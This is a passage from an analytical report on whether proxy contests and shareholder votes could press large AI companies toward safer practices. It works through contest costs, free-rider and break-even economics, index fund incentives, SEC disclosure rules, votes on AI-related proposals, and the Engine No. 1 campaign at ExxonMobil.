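The 2024 Disney contest shows how costs grow with the number of shareholders. Nelson Peltz's hedge fund, Trian, wanted two of the twelve seats, and a smaller fund, Blackwells, ran three candidates of its own. Disney's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) put the company's expected spending at about $40 million. That included roughly $2.5 million for the solicitor Innisfree, which expected to assign about 250 employees to the contest. *The Priciest Shareholder Fight Ever Is Headed to Disney's Boardroom* (Thomas, 2024) reported that Trian expected to spend at least $25 million and Blackwells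 about $6 million. Together, these forecasts exceeded the $60 million spent on the previous record contest, Trian's 2017 campaign at Procter & Gamble.

Individual investors owned more than a third of Disney, an unusually high share. *Rewriting the Proxy Playbook* (McHugh, Goldfarb and Caminiti, 2024) describes two simultaneous campaigns, one aimed at hundreds of institutions and the other at several million small shareholders, most of whom don't vote. Disney made a cartoon in which Ludwig Von Drake explained how to fill in the ballot. Thomas notes that the few small shareholders who vote in contests tend to side with the company, so the effort probably helped the board.

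Shareholders elected neither of Trian's candidates, Peltz and Jay Rasulo. After the vote, Trian (2024) stated that its group held more than $3.5 billion of Disney stock. Most of this wasn't Trian's own money. Months earlier, Disney had pointed out that Isaac Perlmutter, a former executive, owned 78% of the shares Peltz claimed. An ally who already has a large holding saves the challenger much of the expense of buying one. At an AI company, a wealthy early employee who had fallen out with management might be such an ally.

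Spending remained high in 2025. Booth puts Ancora's campaign at U.S. Steel at an estimated $36.5 million and Elliott's campaign at the oil refiner Phillips 66 at about $33 million. It is unclear whether either total includes the company's spending. Ancora's campaign included a demand for company records, a webinar with its proposed chief executive and lobbying in Washington. Elliott had 48 people contacting shareholders and produced a podcast and a YouTube series, while Phillips 66's solicitor supplied more than 60 people. Elliott held more than $2.5 billion of Phillips 66 shares, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Elliott Management Takes Aim at Phillips 66 Board with Director Nominations* (2025). It was set to win two of the four seats it contested, according to preliminary counts reported in Bloomberg Law's *Elliott Set to Win Two Phillips 66 Seats in Proxy Fight* (2025).

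Most contests cost far less. According to Diligent figures reported by Booth, companies budgeted an average of $4.6 million and challengers $1.8 million in 2025, up from $1.6 million and $636,000 in 2015. Challengers who won at least one seat spent nearly $5 million on average, about three times as much as those who won none. But a fund may spend more when it already expects to win, so this doesn't prove that spending wins seats. The cost of a contest at one of the largest AI companies would probably be closer to Disney's than to the average.

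### The company pays for one side

The board spends the company's money on the contest from the first day, so all shareholders bear the cost. Disney's $40 million budget came to roughly two cents for each of its about 1.83 billion shares. Shareholders who wanted Peltz on the board therefore bore part of the cost of defeating the Trian group, and the group's own portion was about $700,000.

A challenger pays its own costs first and can hope for reimbursement mainly if it wins. The company can pay the sitting directors' expenses whatever the result, as long as they fought the contest in good faith. *Missing in Activism* (2010), a law review article on contested elections, cites the New York case *Rosenfeld v. Fairchild* (1955) for this difference. Courts require the dispute to concern company policy rather than a purely personal struggle for power, but a disagreement over how fast to release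 AI models would easily qualify.

A fund that wins only a few board seats may not recover what it spent on the contest. If it wins three of nine seats, the other six directors can refuse to repay it. A fund that wins a majority has the votes to approve reimbursement, though its directors still have to justify the payment as fair to the company. Some boards agree to cover part of a challenger's expenses in a settlement.

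Like a board's other defences, these rules protect reckless and cautious directors alike.

### Everyone else shares the gain

The challenger also keeps very little of the value it creates. If a fund owns 0.02% of a company worth $3 trillion and its campaign raises the company's value by 1%, shareholders gain $30 billion, of which the fund receives $6 million. A campaign that cost $15 million would therefore leave the fund with a $9 million loss.

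Economists call this a free-rider problem: people who can benefit from an effort without paying for it have little reason to contribute. The other shareholders could all share the cost and still profit greatly, but each would profit more by letting someone else pay. At Disney, Vanguard held 8% of the shares and BlackRock 6.6%, while the Trian group, which was paying for the campaign, held less than 2%. Vanguard and BlackRock stood to gain several times as much as the Trian group from any rise in the share price.

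Disney's shares rose sharply before the vote, by about 50% in six months according to Trian (Fortune, 2024). If the group held its stake throughout, it made more than $1 billion on paper, even though it lost the election. It is unclear how much of the rise Trian caused. The shares rose more than 12% in one day in February, after Disney reported better earnings than investors had expected and announced several new ventures. Trian's pressure may have hastened some of those announcements, but it didn't produce the earnings on its own.

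An investor who bought the whole company would keep all the later gain, but shareholders may not sell unless the price already includes that gain. Burkart and Lee attribute this argument to the economists Grossman and Hart. Suppose the shares trade at $100 and everyone expects them to be worth $110 under a new owner. A small shareholder who keeps her shares while others sell will have shares worth $110, so she won't sell for $105. If all the shareholders reason like this, the buyer has to offer $110 and makes nothing on the shares it buys.

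### When a contest pays

A short formula brings these points together. Let *s* be the fraction of the company that the challenger owns, *p* its chance of success, *g* the proportional gain in the company's value if it succeeds, *V* the company's value and *C* the cost of the campaign. For an investor who cares only about the expected return on these shares, a contest pays when:

s × p × g × V > C

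In a hypothetical example, a fund owns 0.02% of a $3 trillion company, a stake worth $600 million. Its campaign to replace the board costs $15 million and has a 30% chance of success. Better directors would raise the company's value by 1%. This could happen if management's haste created a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost the company a fifth of its value, and the new board removed that risk completely.

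The fund would gain $6 million if it won. With a 30% chance of winning, its expected gain is $1.8 million, but the contest would cost it $15 million. To break even, it would need a $5 billion position, or about 0.17% of the company.

A few changes to the assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Assumption changed | Break-even position | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | 0.17% |
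| Company repays the challenger if it wins | $3.5 billion | 0.12% |
| Chance of success is 10% | $15 billion | 0.5% |
| Gain in value is 0.1% | $50 billion | 1.7% |
| Campaign costs $1.8 million | $600 million | 0.02% |

A 1% gain may seem too low. Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008), in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*, studied American campaigns from 2001 to 2006 and found that shares rose by about 7% around the announcement, after adjusting for wider market movements. Investors don't yet know at that point whether the campaign will succeed, so the 7% corresponds to *p* times *g*, which is 0.3% in the example. At 7%, a $15 million campaign would break even on a position of $214 million.

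But a 7% rise at this company would be worth $210 billion. The funds in that study proposed strategic, operational and financial changes, whose benefits investors can estimate fairly quickly. Better handling of AI risk mostly reduces the chance of a disaster, and the share price may hardly reflect this until one happens somewhere.

The break-even position in dollars is *C* / (*p* × *g*), which does not depend on the company's value. With the same chance of success and proportional gain, a fund would therefore also need $5 billion at a $100 billion company. That would buy 5% of the shares, enough votes to get the board's attention. At the $3 trillion company, $5 billion buys almost no influence, so the chance of success is probably lower.

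The gain is also likely to be a smaller proportion of a larger company's value. Suppose better safety testing would save either company $1 billion in expected losses. With a 30% chance of success and a $15 million campaign, the challenger would need 5% of the shares to break even in both cases. That stake costs $5 billion at the smaller company and $150 billion at the larger one. Even $5 billion is hard to raise. Cetemen notes that five activists were involved at Salesforce in 2022, when it was worth about $130 billion, and none of them reached 5%.

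At the largest companies, then, the position is a greater obstacle than the cost of the campaign. On a $5 billion holding, a 0.3% fall in the share price loses the fund $15 million, as much as the whole campaign costs, and shares in technology companies often move more than that in a day. The fund should also count the risk of holding so much of one stock as a cost. If it would pay more than 0.3% of the position's value to avoid that risk, this cost exceeds the expected gain at every size of position, and buying more shares increases the net loss.

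Investors who already own the shares do not have this problem. An index fund manager with 8% of the company would manage $240 billion of its stock, and its funds could expect to gain $720 million from the contest. That gain would go to the funds' investors, though, and the manager would earn only a slightly larger fee. Brochet and colleagues observe that highly diversified funds usually can't use activism that relies on a large stake, and instead influence companies through their votes.

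### When safety lowers the company's value

The analysis so far has assumed that the safer policy is also the more profitable one. If safety costs the company more than it saves, *g* is negative, and so is the left side of the formula. The challenger then cannot break even on that company's shares alone, and a larger stake increases its loss.

The safety measure discussed earlier cost a company $70 million on balance and saved outsiders $500 million. If a fund with 0.17% of the shares got its candidates elected and they adopted the measure, the fund would lose only about $120,000 on its shares. The campaign would cost far more, at $15 million, and the fund would have no profit on its shares to cover it.

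Few of the investors who usually run proxy contests would run one over AI risk. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The director's guide to shareholder activism* (2024) finds that environmental or social issues are fundamental to a campaign only "in limited cases", although some funds do have such aims. Kenneth Mantel, a lawyer quoted by Booth, describes his activist clients as "economically motivated" and thinks they should be.

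A rich donor might still think a 30% chance of making a powerful company safer is worth $15 million. Diversified investors might also gain through their other holdings. A challenger with very few shares can win if enough of these investors agree with it, as the fund Engine No. 1 did at ExxonMobil in 2021. Both the donor and the diversified investors would have to persuade other shareholders to vote for something that makes this company less valuable.

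A challenger who wants less safety would profit from winning, but small savings won't cover the cost of a contest either. Scrapping the $70 million measure would give shareholders $70 million, and at a 30% chance of success a challenger would need to own 71% of the company to recover its costs. Management can therefore keep or drop such a measure without much fear of a contest. But if holding back a model cost the $3 trillion company 5% of its value, a $1 billion stake would be enough to make a contest worthwhile.

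### Would cheaper campaigns change this?

However, campaigns may become much cheaper. If a contest cost $1.8 million, the average challenger's budget in 2025, the fund with $600 million of shares would break even. With universal proxy cards, a challenger doesn't have to persuade shareholders to back its whole slate, and AI tools could draft documents, analyse voting records and write to small shareholders for very little money.

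The cards don't seem to have made contests cheaper so far. Booth blames them for part of the increase in costs, because each candidate now faces something like a separate referendum, which gives both sides more people to attack and defend. Costs were already rising before the cards arrived in 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the increase they caused.

Activists increasingly use AI to choose their targets, according to a Diligent report described in Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026). But the board can buy the same tools with company money. If a persuasive message costs almost nothing, both sides will probably send more of them and spend the savings on something the other side lacks.

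A challenger might also get what it wants by settling without a vote. Challengers who settled in 2025 spent about $700,000 on average, by Booth's figures. At that cost, even a $233 million position would be worthwhile on the earlier assumptions. But a board has less reason to settle if it thinks the challenger will back down, and the directors can calculate that a $15 million contest would cost the fund $13.2 million more than it could expect to gain. The threat of a contest would be more believable if contests cost less.

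Cheaper campaigns would therefore help most where safety is also good for the share price and the challenger already owns the stock. A fund that had to buy a large position would still risk losing money on it. If the safer policy made the company less valuable, the fund would not profit on its shares even if the campaign cost nothing.

Reducing the cost of a proxy contest would not secure the votes to win it. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) concludes that, after four seasons, universal proxy cards have made a single seat easier to win and a board majority "nearly impossible". A fund would need that majority to replace the chief executive over AI risk.

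## Whose votes decide, and what those investors want from AI

To win a majority of the board, a challenger needs votes from other investors, who may not have thought much about the dispute. At most large American companies, these investors are mainly institutions that vote shares they bought with other people's savings.

### The electorate

Index fund managers usually form one of the largest blocs of votes. An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, and can't sell a company's shares even if the fund's manager dislikes how that company is run. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, often called the Big Three, dominate the business. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, estimate that the Big Three vote about 25% of the shares in S&P 500 companies and could vote as much as 40% within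 two decades.

Active funds, including hedge funds, choose which companies to own and can sell when they are unhappy. Pension funds invest for retirees, and some public ones, such as California's, have often opposed boards over social issues. Insiders (founders, executives and directors) nearly always vote, usually for the board. Broadridge, which distributes most American ballots, has found that individual investors vote about three in ten of their shares, while institutions vote around eight in ten or more.

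A hypothetical company shows how turnout changes each group's weight:

| Holders | Share of the stock | Proportion they vote | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund managers | 25% | 100% | 35% |
| Active funds | 30% | 80% | 34% |
| Pension funds | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Individuals | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| Insiders | 5% | 100% | 7% |

If the Big Three index fund managers and the insiders all support the board, a challenger needs about 87% of the other votes. If the Big Three's votes split evenly, it needs 56%. A challenger therefore has little chance of winning without support from at least some of the Big Three.

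### Why index fund managers don't start contests

Suppose an index fund manager holds 8% of a $3 trillion company for its clients, and better directors would raise the company's value by 1%. The clients would gain $2.4 billion. If the manager charges 0.04% a year, it would earn about $1 million more in fees each year. At the 10% discount rate that Bebchuk and Hirst use in their example, those future fees are worth about $10 million today. A $15 million contest to replace the directors would therefore lose the manager money even if it were certain to win, although its clients would gain $160 for every dollar it spent.

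Competition doesn't solve this problem. If Vanguard paid for a contest, BlackRock's funds tracking the same index would gain just as much, so Vanguard couldn't use the result to attract BlackRock's customers. If Vanguard raised its fees to cover the cost, its funds would do worse than BlackRock's.

Opposing management can also cost an index fund manager business. Many American companies offer their employees retirement accounts known as 401(k) plans, which supplied between 14% and 20% of each Big Three manager's American client assets in 2017. Executives may influence which managers their company chooses. Bebchuk and Hirst show that a manager does better by siding with management, even when this hurts its clients, if:

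clients' gain from opposing management < manager's cost of opposing management / manager's share of the gain

In the example, the manager receives about $10 million in fees on the clients' $2.4 billion gain, or 0.4%. If opposing management would cost the manager $10 million in lost business, opposition would pay only if the clients gained more than $2.5 billion, slightly more than the 1% improvement would give them.

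Many fund managers separate the staff who vote from the staff who sell, so that their votes don't favour particular customers. But a fund manager can still please all its potential customers by adopting voting policies that favour company management at every company. Bebchuk and Hirst cite a study by Davis and Kim, which found that fund companies with more business ties were less likely to support shareholder proposals that management opposed.

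The Big Three's record fits this account. Bebchuk and Hirst counted about 2,600 director nominations at American companies from 2007 to 2018, and the Big Three made none of them. In the three managers' own reports on their talks with companies, Bebchuk and Hirst found no talks prompted by poor financial performance.

Other scholars are more optimistic. Kahan and Rock argue that the Big Three are so large that even low fees give them a reason to vote carefully. Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon argue that index funds compete with active funds and can rely on activist hedge funds to find badly run companies. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the Big Three have some incentive to invest in oversight, but think it is much weaker than their clients would want. They also point out that companies often perform badly for years before an activist appears.

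Relying on hedge funds to start contests is a serious weakness for addressing AI risk. An index fund manager can decide a contest that someone else starts, but hedge funds look for a profit, and a contest over AI safety will rarely meet the break-even condition.

### Disclosure rules that discourage influence

Federal law gives large investors another reason to keep quiet. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose the stake on one of two forms. Schedule 13D is due within five business days and must be updated within two business days of any material change. Schedule 13G is shorter and needs less frequent updates, but institutions and other passive investors can usually choose it only if they certify that they are not trying to change or influence control of the company.

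The Big Three hold more than 5% of thousands of companies and trade constantly, so filing Schedule 13D would be very expensive for them. Each manager would bear that cost, while its funds' investors would receive most of any benefit. From 2007 to 2018, Vanguard and State Street filed no Schedule 13Ds. BlackRock filed nine, none of them to change the board of an established listed company.

An answer added to SEC staff guidance in February 2025 allows an investor that uses Schedule 13G to tell management what it thinks about an issue and how this might affect its vote (SEC, 2017). The investor may lose the right to use Schedule 13G if it pressures management, for example by making its votes for directors depend on a particular social or political policy. It loses that right if it calls on management to accept someone else's board candidates.

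An asset manager holding 8% of an AI company could therefore say that it worries about rushed releases. It would be risky for the manager to add that it will not vote for the chair unless the company postpones its next model, even though that threat is most likely to change management's mind.

Many institutions cancelled or delayed meetings after the 2025 guidance, or attended in "listen-only" mode, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Updates Schedule 13G Interpretive Guidance Addressing Routine Shareholder Engagement*. The SEC's staff relaxed its position slightly on 2 September 2026. An investor can now be more confident about accepting a company's invitation to discuss its votes, asking what a company's disclosures mean, or explaining its views to someone soliciting votes. Gibson Dunn notes that this last group seems to include challengers, but an investor that campaigns for their candidates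 still can't keep using Schedule 13G.

Forming an alliance is also risky. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organisation, warns that if regulators treat an index fund and an activist as a group, the fund must file Schedule 13D even if the activist owns less than 5%. A challenger on AI safety could present its case to Vanguard, but Vanguard would have good reason not to promise support in advance.

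### Client-directed voting and proxy advisers

The largest managers are also giving up some of their votes. BlackRock began letting some institutional clients direct the votes on their portion of its funds in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street have since introduced programmes for other investors. Clients generally choose a voting policy from a menu instead of deciding each vote. Vanguard's menu has included a policy of following the board's recommendations.

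Letting clients choose how their shares are voted might represent their views better, but it makes a challenger's job harder. If a manager holds 8% of a company and clients with a quarter of that stake choose their own voting policies, the manager controls only 6% of the votes. The other 2% follow policies written without this contest in mind. A saver with $10,000 in an index fund has even less reason than the manager to study a company's record on AI safety.

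Institutions have traditionally saved effort by using proxy advisers, firms that research companies and recommend how to vote. The largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. An ISS recommendation helps a small challenger because it reaches hundreds of institutions that the challenger may not have time to visit.

The advisers' position weakened in 2025 and 2026. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop offering a standard set of recommendations in 2027 and help clients apply their own views instead. In December, President Trump ordered regulators to examine the advisers more closely. JPMorgan's asset management business said in January 2026 that it would stop using the advisers for American votes and rely on its own AI system.

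ISS still seems to matter a good deal. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that ISS's recommendations were associated with sharp differences in voting results, though some of this must be because ISS and investors reach the same judgement independently. Even so, if fewer institutions follow a common adviser, a challenger has to persuade more of them individually, which costs more.

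### What shareholders want when they disagree

It is easy to speak of management defying "shareholders' preferences", but shareholders may not have a common preference. Suppose an AI company has finished a model and three groups, each with a third of the votes, disagree about what to do with it:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who want growth | Release now | Delay | Cancel |
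| Investors who fear lawsuits | Delay | Cancel | Release now |
| Investors who think testing won't help | Cancel | Release now | Delay |

The last group thinks the model is dangerous and that a delay would lose the market to a rival without making the model safer. Investors with two-thirds of the votes prefer releasing the model now to delaying it. Two-thirds also prefer delaying it to cancelling it, and two-thirds prefer cancelling it to releasing it now, so a majority would prefer a different option whichever one management chooses.

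Real shareholders may not be divided so neatly. But even a clear majority for delay could be hard to detect, because shareholders vote on directors, not on the release. A shareholder who votes for the existing board may like its AI policy, or may dislike it but trust the challenger even less.

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales consider what shareholders value. Milton Friedman had argued that companies should make money and leave shareholders to support good causes with their share of it. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only when shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In their example, a shareholder who opposes gun violence might find it much cheaper to stop Walmart from selling high-capacity ammunition magazines than to prevent the resulting deaths. An AI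 company that publishes a dangerous model creates a similar problem, because shareholders cannot recall the copies by donating money.

The safety measure discussed earlier cost its company a net $70 million but left society $430 million better off. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $70 from the measure. If she cares a thousandth as much about other people's money as about her own, she would value society's gain at $430,000. She would therefore vote for the measure if her vote decided the matter, even though she is almost entirely selfish. On this view, management could follow shareholders' preferences and still lower the share price.

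Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to ask shareholders about such choices. They also recognise that a takeover can undo what shareholders choose. A buyer who plans to reverse their choice can offer a higher price for the shares, and each small shareholder may accept because her own decision hardly affects whether the takeover succeeds.

Their argument is also weaker when funds hold most of the votes. The shareholder in the example may own her shares through a manager that considers only financial returns, or she may never learn about the measure. People who own no shares have no vote, even if they bear most of the risk. The argument does show that a falling share price alone does not prove that management has ignored its shareholders.

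### Universal owners

Diversified investors, such as the "universal owners" who hold a small piece of nearly every listed company, might support costly safety measures for purely financial reasons. When one company harms others, these investors lose money on their shares in the others, as the shareholder who sued Meta argued.

Suppose a safer AI policy costs one company $30 billion, and an investor owns the same fraction of that company as of other companies worth $60 trillion in total. The investor gains if the policy raises the value of the other companies by more than 0.05%. The size of the fraction doesn't matter, because it reduces the cost and the benefit equally. The argument seems particularly strong for AI, since a serious cyberattack or a financial panic could easily cost the market more than 0.05%.

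If rivals that the owner also holds capture $15 billion of the company's loss, the owner's net cost is halved and the required gain falls to 0.025%. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the following month, the other companies are no safer and the benefit may disappear. The delay might also hurt companies that would have used the model to become more productive. If it lowers the value of the $60 trillion, a universal owner is worse off. An owner that expects large productivity gains might therefore press for faster releases.

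Roberto Tallarita is sceptical of the wider argument. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), which focuses on climate change, he points out that a fund manager runs many funds with different holdings and owes duties to each. A fund that holds only technology companies could lose from a policy that helps a fund holding the whole market. Managers also have limited influence over private companies and companies with controlling shareholders, which is a problem in AI.

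The manager's own incentives are weak for the reasons that Bebchuk and Hirst give. If the safer policy raised the other companies' $60 trillion value by 0.1%, they would gain $60 billion. The owner's 8% share of that gain would be $4.8 billion, or $2.4 billion after subtracting its share of the $30 billion cost. A manager charging 0.04% would again earn only about $1 million more a year.

Acting on the argument could also bring legal trouble. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. In August 2025, a judge allowed most of the case to proceed. A manager that asked several AI companies to slow down together could face a similar lawsuit, although a coordinated delay might work better than a delay by one company.

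Even a rational universal owner would count only harm that lowers the value of its investments. An AI failure that killed many poor people could damage its portfolio far less than an outage that closed a stock exchange for a week. The universal-owner argument gives shareholders reason to prevent more kinds of harm, but it doesn't make their interests the same as the public's.

### How shareholders have voted on AI

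Investors' votes on shareholder proposals show some of what they want from AI. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists proposals on subjects including board oversight, privacy, child safety, misinformation, energy use and weapons. Most of the proposals concerned social issues. The typical request is for a report, so a shareholder can support one without wanting the company to build its models more slowly.

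Some early proposals did fairly well. In 2022, about 40% of the votes at Amazon supported a report on its facial recognition service. At Microsoft, a request for a report on AI misinformation won about 21% in December 2023, and a request for one on the data used to train AI won about 36% a year later. A proposal on AI transparency won about 37% at Apple in February 2024.

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Support for all shareholder proposals at a much wider group of American companies averaged 24% in the first half of 2026, according to the *2026 Proxy Season Review* on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

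These figures understate support among outside investors, because founders hold 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. If the founders voted against every proposal and everyone else voted, dividing each result by the outside investors' share of the votes gives an estimate of their support. If some outside investors didn't vote, support among those who did would be higher than this estimate.

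| Subject of the 2026 proposal | Company | All votes | Outside holders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from the data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | At least 26% |
| Risks from the data used for AI | Meta | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| AI's energy use and climate goals | Alphabet | 7.4% | At least 16% |
| AI's energy use and climate goals | Meta | 6.9% | At least 18% |
| AI's energy use and climate goals | Amazon | 18.4% | No founder majority to remove |
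| Audit committee's responsibility for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | At least 8% |

Outside investors' support for the climate proposals appears roughly equal at all three companies when the founders' votes are excluded. Including those votes makes the proposals seem much more popular at Amazon than at the other two. The proposals asked how each company would meet its climate commitments despite AI's demand for energy (Insurance Journal, 2026). All three boards opposed them, saying the companies already disclosed enough.

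Votes on directors may hide even more discontent. Barchart, a financial data and news service, reports that every Meta nominee won at least 82% of the vote in 2026, and that holders of 92% of the voting power took part. If Mark Zuckerberg voted for every nominee, one who received 82% would have lost about half the votes cast by other shareholders. The figures don't show how much of that opposition, if any, concerned AI.

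The proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI came closest of these to changing how the board oversees risk, and it received the least support. Glass Lewis suggests that investors will not override a board unless someone identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that they may have thought the committee already had too much to do. That explanation is reasonable, and it implies that a challenger who wants to replace directors before anything has gone wrong would struggle to win investors' votes.

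The fall since 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that investors are less worried. The proposals' subjects changed, and large managers became much less willing to support environmental and social proposals of any kind. By its own count, BlackRock backed 47% of those proposals in 2021 and fewer than 2% in 2025. Vanguard backed none in 2024 or 2025.

Boards also kept some shareholder proposals off the ballot. For the 2026 season, the SEC's staff largely stopped reviewing companies' decisions to exclude proposals, even before the commission proposed to repeal the rule governing such proposals. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that season, and none reached a vote. In 2025, when the staff still reviewed such requests, Amazon tried to exclude twelve, and four reached the ballot.

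### Activists who want more from AI

Activist investors have mostly treated AI as a question about the share price. Legal 500's *When AI Becomes The Activist's Thesis* (2026) reports that activists increasingly asked whether a company would gain or lose customers because of AI, and what its shares should therefore be worth, although many people had expected campaigns in 2026 to focus on directors' expertise and companies' disclosure of AI risk.

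Findell Capital argued in May that investors had wrongly dismissed the design software company Figma as an AI "laggard". Three months later, Engine Capital (unrelated to Engine No. 1) told EPAM Systems, an IT services company, that the market expected AI to hurt its business. Engine Capital wanted EPAM to buy back $750 million of its shares quickly or look for a buyer. Randian Capital wanted Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to run a leaner business. In Britain, Lauro Asset Management asked the property company Segro to move its data centres into a separate business.

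None of the campaigns that Legal 500 describes was about making AI safer. The election contests early in the 2026 season also had little to do with developing AI. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard*, compiled before 27 May, lists four contests, at a payments company, a supermarket chain, a publisher and a bank.

Activists have so far concentrated on companies that investors think AI will hurt, but this could change. Legal 500 compares the pattern with the internet boom, when activists targeted old industries first and technology companies only after their shares had crashed. If spending on AI slows, activists may tell AI developers to stop building data centres and return the cash to shareholders. This could slow the development of more powerful models, but an activist who wants to save money might also cut the safety team.

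### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The closest precedent for a board contest over AI risk was about climate change. In December 2020, a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 announced it would seek four of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board. The fund owned about $40 million of the company's shares, or roughly 0.02%.

Engine No. 1 presented climate change as a threat to Exxon's profits. It argued that Exxon had spent too much on projects with poor returns, had no credible plan for a decline in oil demand, and had no independent directors with experience running an energy business. The argument was easier to accept because Exxon had performed worse than its competitors for years and lost $22 billion in 2020.

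The fund's four candidates matched this argument. Gregory Goff had run the oil refiner Andeavor, and Kaisa Hietala had led the renewable fuels business at Neste, a Finnish refiner. Alexander Karsner had overseen renewable energy at the US Energy Department, and Anders Runevad had run the wind turbine maker Vestas. Exxon couldn't easily portray them as campaigners who knew nothing about the industry.

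The California State Teachers' Retirement System supported the campaign from the start, and the large public pension funds CalPERS and New York State Common joined later. Exxon responded by adding directors of its own choice and announcing a carbon capture business. ISS recommended three of the challenger's candidates, and Glass Lewis recommended two.

The Big Three index fund managers, which together held about a fifth of Exxon, then decided the outcome. BlackRock voted for three of the candidates, Vanguard for two, and State Street for part of the slate. At the meeting in May 2021, shareholders elected Goff, Hietala and Karsner.

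Engine No. 1 had budgeted about $30 million for the contest but reportedly spent $12.5 million. Exxon expected to spend at least $35 million more than on an ordinary meeting. To recover $12.5 million from a $40 million position, the fund needed the shares to rise by 31%. They rose by about 40% between the announcement and the vote, but oil prices had also recovered strongly, so the campaign doesn't explain the whole rise. The fund also gained publicity and launched an exchange-traded fund with the ticker VOTE a few weeks later.

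Exxon remained the same kind of company after the new directors joined, and Darren Woods stayed on as chief executive. Later in 2021, Exxon promised to invest $15 billion over six years in reducing emissions, and it then set a target of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The target left out the much larger emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices, Exxon earned a record $56 billion in 2022. In 2023, with all three of the challenger's directors on the board, it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion.

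Exxon also became more aggressive towards its critics. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to keep their climate proposal off the ballot, and continued the case after they withdrew the proposal. CalPERS protested by voting against every Exxon director that May, but the directors received about 95% of the votes on average. In December 2025 Exxon cut its planned low-carbon spending up to 2030 from $30 billion to $20 billion.

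Exxon has also made its large base of individual investors more useful to the board. In September 2025, the SEC's staff accepted Exxon's plan to let these investors give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. They can choose whether the instruction covers contested elections. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that shareholders approved a move to Texas in 2026. Texas law lets companies restrict shareholder proposals to investors with at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes, but this limit doesn't apply to board nominations.

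### What would carry over to an AI company

A board contest like Exxon's could succeed at Microsoft, Amazon or Apple, where no founder controls a majority of the votes, but not at Alphabet or Meta while their founders oppose it. A challenger would want candidates who had run technology businesses and understood safety testing, so that investors could vote for them without feeling they were choosing activists over experts.

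The financial argument would be harder to make at a successful AI company than at Exxon, where investors had seen years of poor returns. The challenger would have to ask investors to worry about a disaster that hadn't happened, and probably to interfere with a strategy that was making them rich. A costly failure would help the challenger's case, especially if a rival had avoided it through better testing.

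Large investors were also more receptive in 2021. BlackRock and Vanguard can still vote for a challenger's candidates without filing Schedule 13D, and might do so if the current directors had performed badly enough. But their recent votes on environmental and social proposals suggest they would want a much stronger financial case than a general concern about AI provides.

Exxon's next moves are a warning to anyone who wins on that financial case. When oil became highly profitable again, the argument for changing direction lost much of its force, and the directors had duties to Exxon, whatever the voters had hoped for. Directors elected because rushed AI releases might lead to expensive lawsuits would face the same problem if the lawsuits never came and faster rivals made more money. Three such directors on a board of twelve would also need four more votes to slow the company down.

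## How often contests happen and how they end

Few challengers get as far as Engine No. 1 did at Exxon. Only a small fraction of listed companies face an activist campaign, meaning any public push by a shareholder for change. Some activists nominate candidates for the board, but many of these settle or give up before shareholders vote. Those who reach a vote may win no seats or only a few, and hardly any win a majority. Published counts come from different stages of this process, so two accurate figures can give very different impressions of how safe directors are.

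### Contests from 1996 to 2005

In 2003 the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz told the SEC that shareholders ran election contests "on a regular basis". Bebchuk (2007), in *The Myth of the Shareholder Franchise*, tested this claim against ten years of records. He began with a list by the proxy solicitor Georgeson of every case from 1996 to 2005 in which a challenger had filed a proxy statement. There were 303, or about 30 a year. He then used company filings to sort them by purpose:

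| What the challenger wanted | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different directors to run the company | 118 |
| A takeover or sale of the company | 88 |
| Something other than electing directors, such as defeating a merger | 74 |
| Changes to an investment fund | 23 |

A contest started by an investor worried about AI risk would belong with the 118, because the investor would want the company to continue under different directors. The takeover contests also threatened boards, but a winning bidder would have bought the company rather than run it differently for the same shareholders. Bebchuk counted doubtful cases among the 118, so that number is probably a little too high.

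Of the 118 companies, 61 were worth $50 million or less, and only 24 were worth more than $200 million. Challengers won 45 of the 118 contests, or 38%, so those who tried had a reasonable chance. But only eight of those wins were at companies worth more than $200 million, fewer than one a year nationwide. Bebchuk says challengers gained control in these eight cases, but his category also seems to include contests for only some of the seats, so even fewer boards may have had a new majority.

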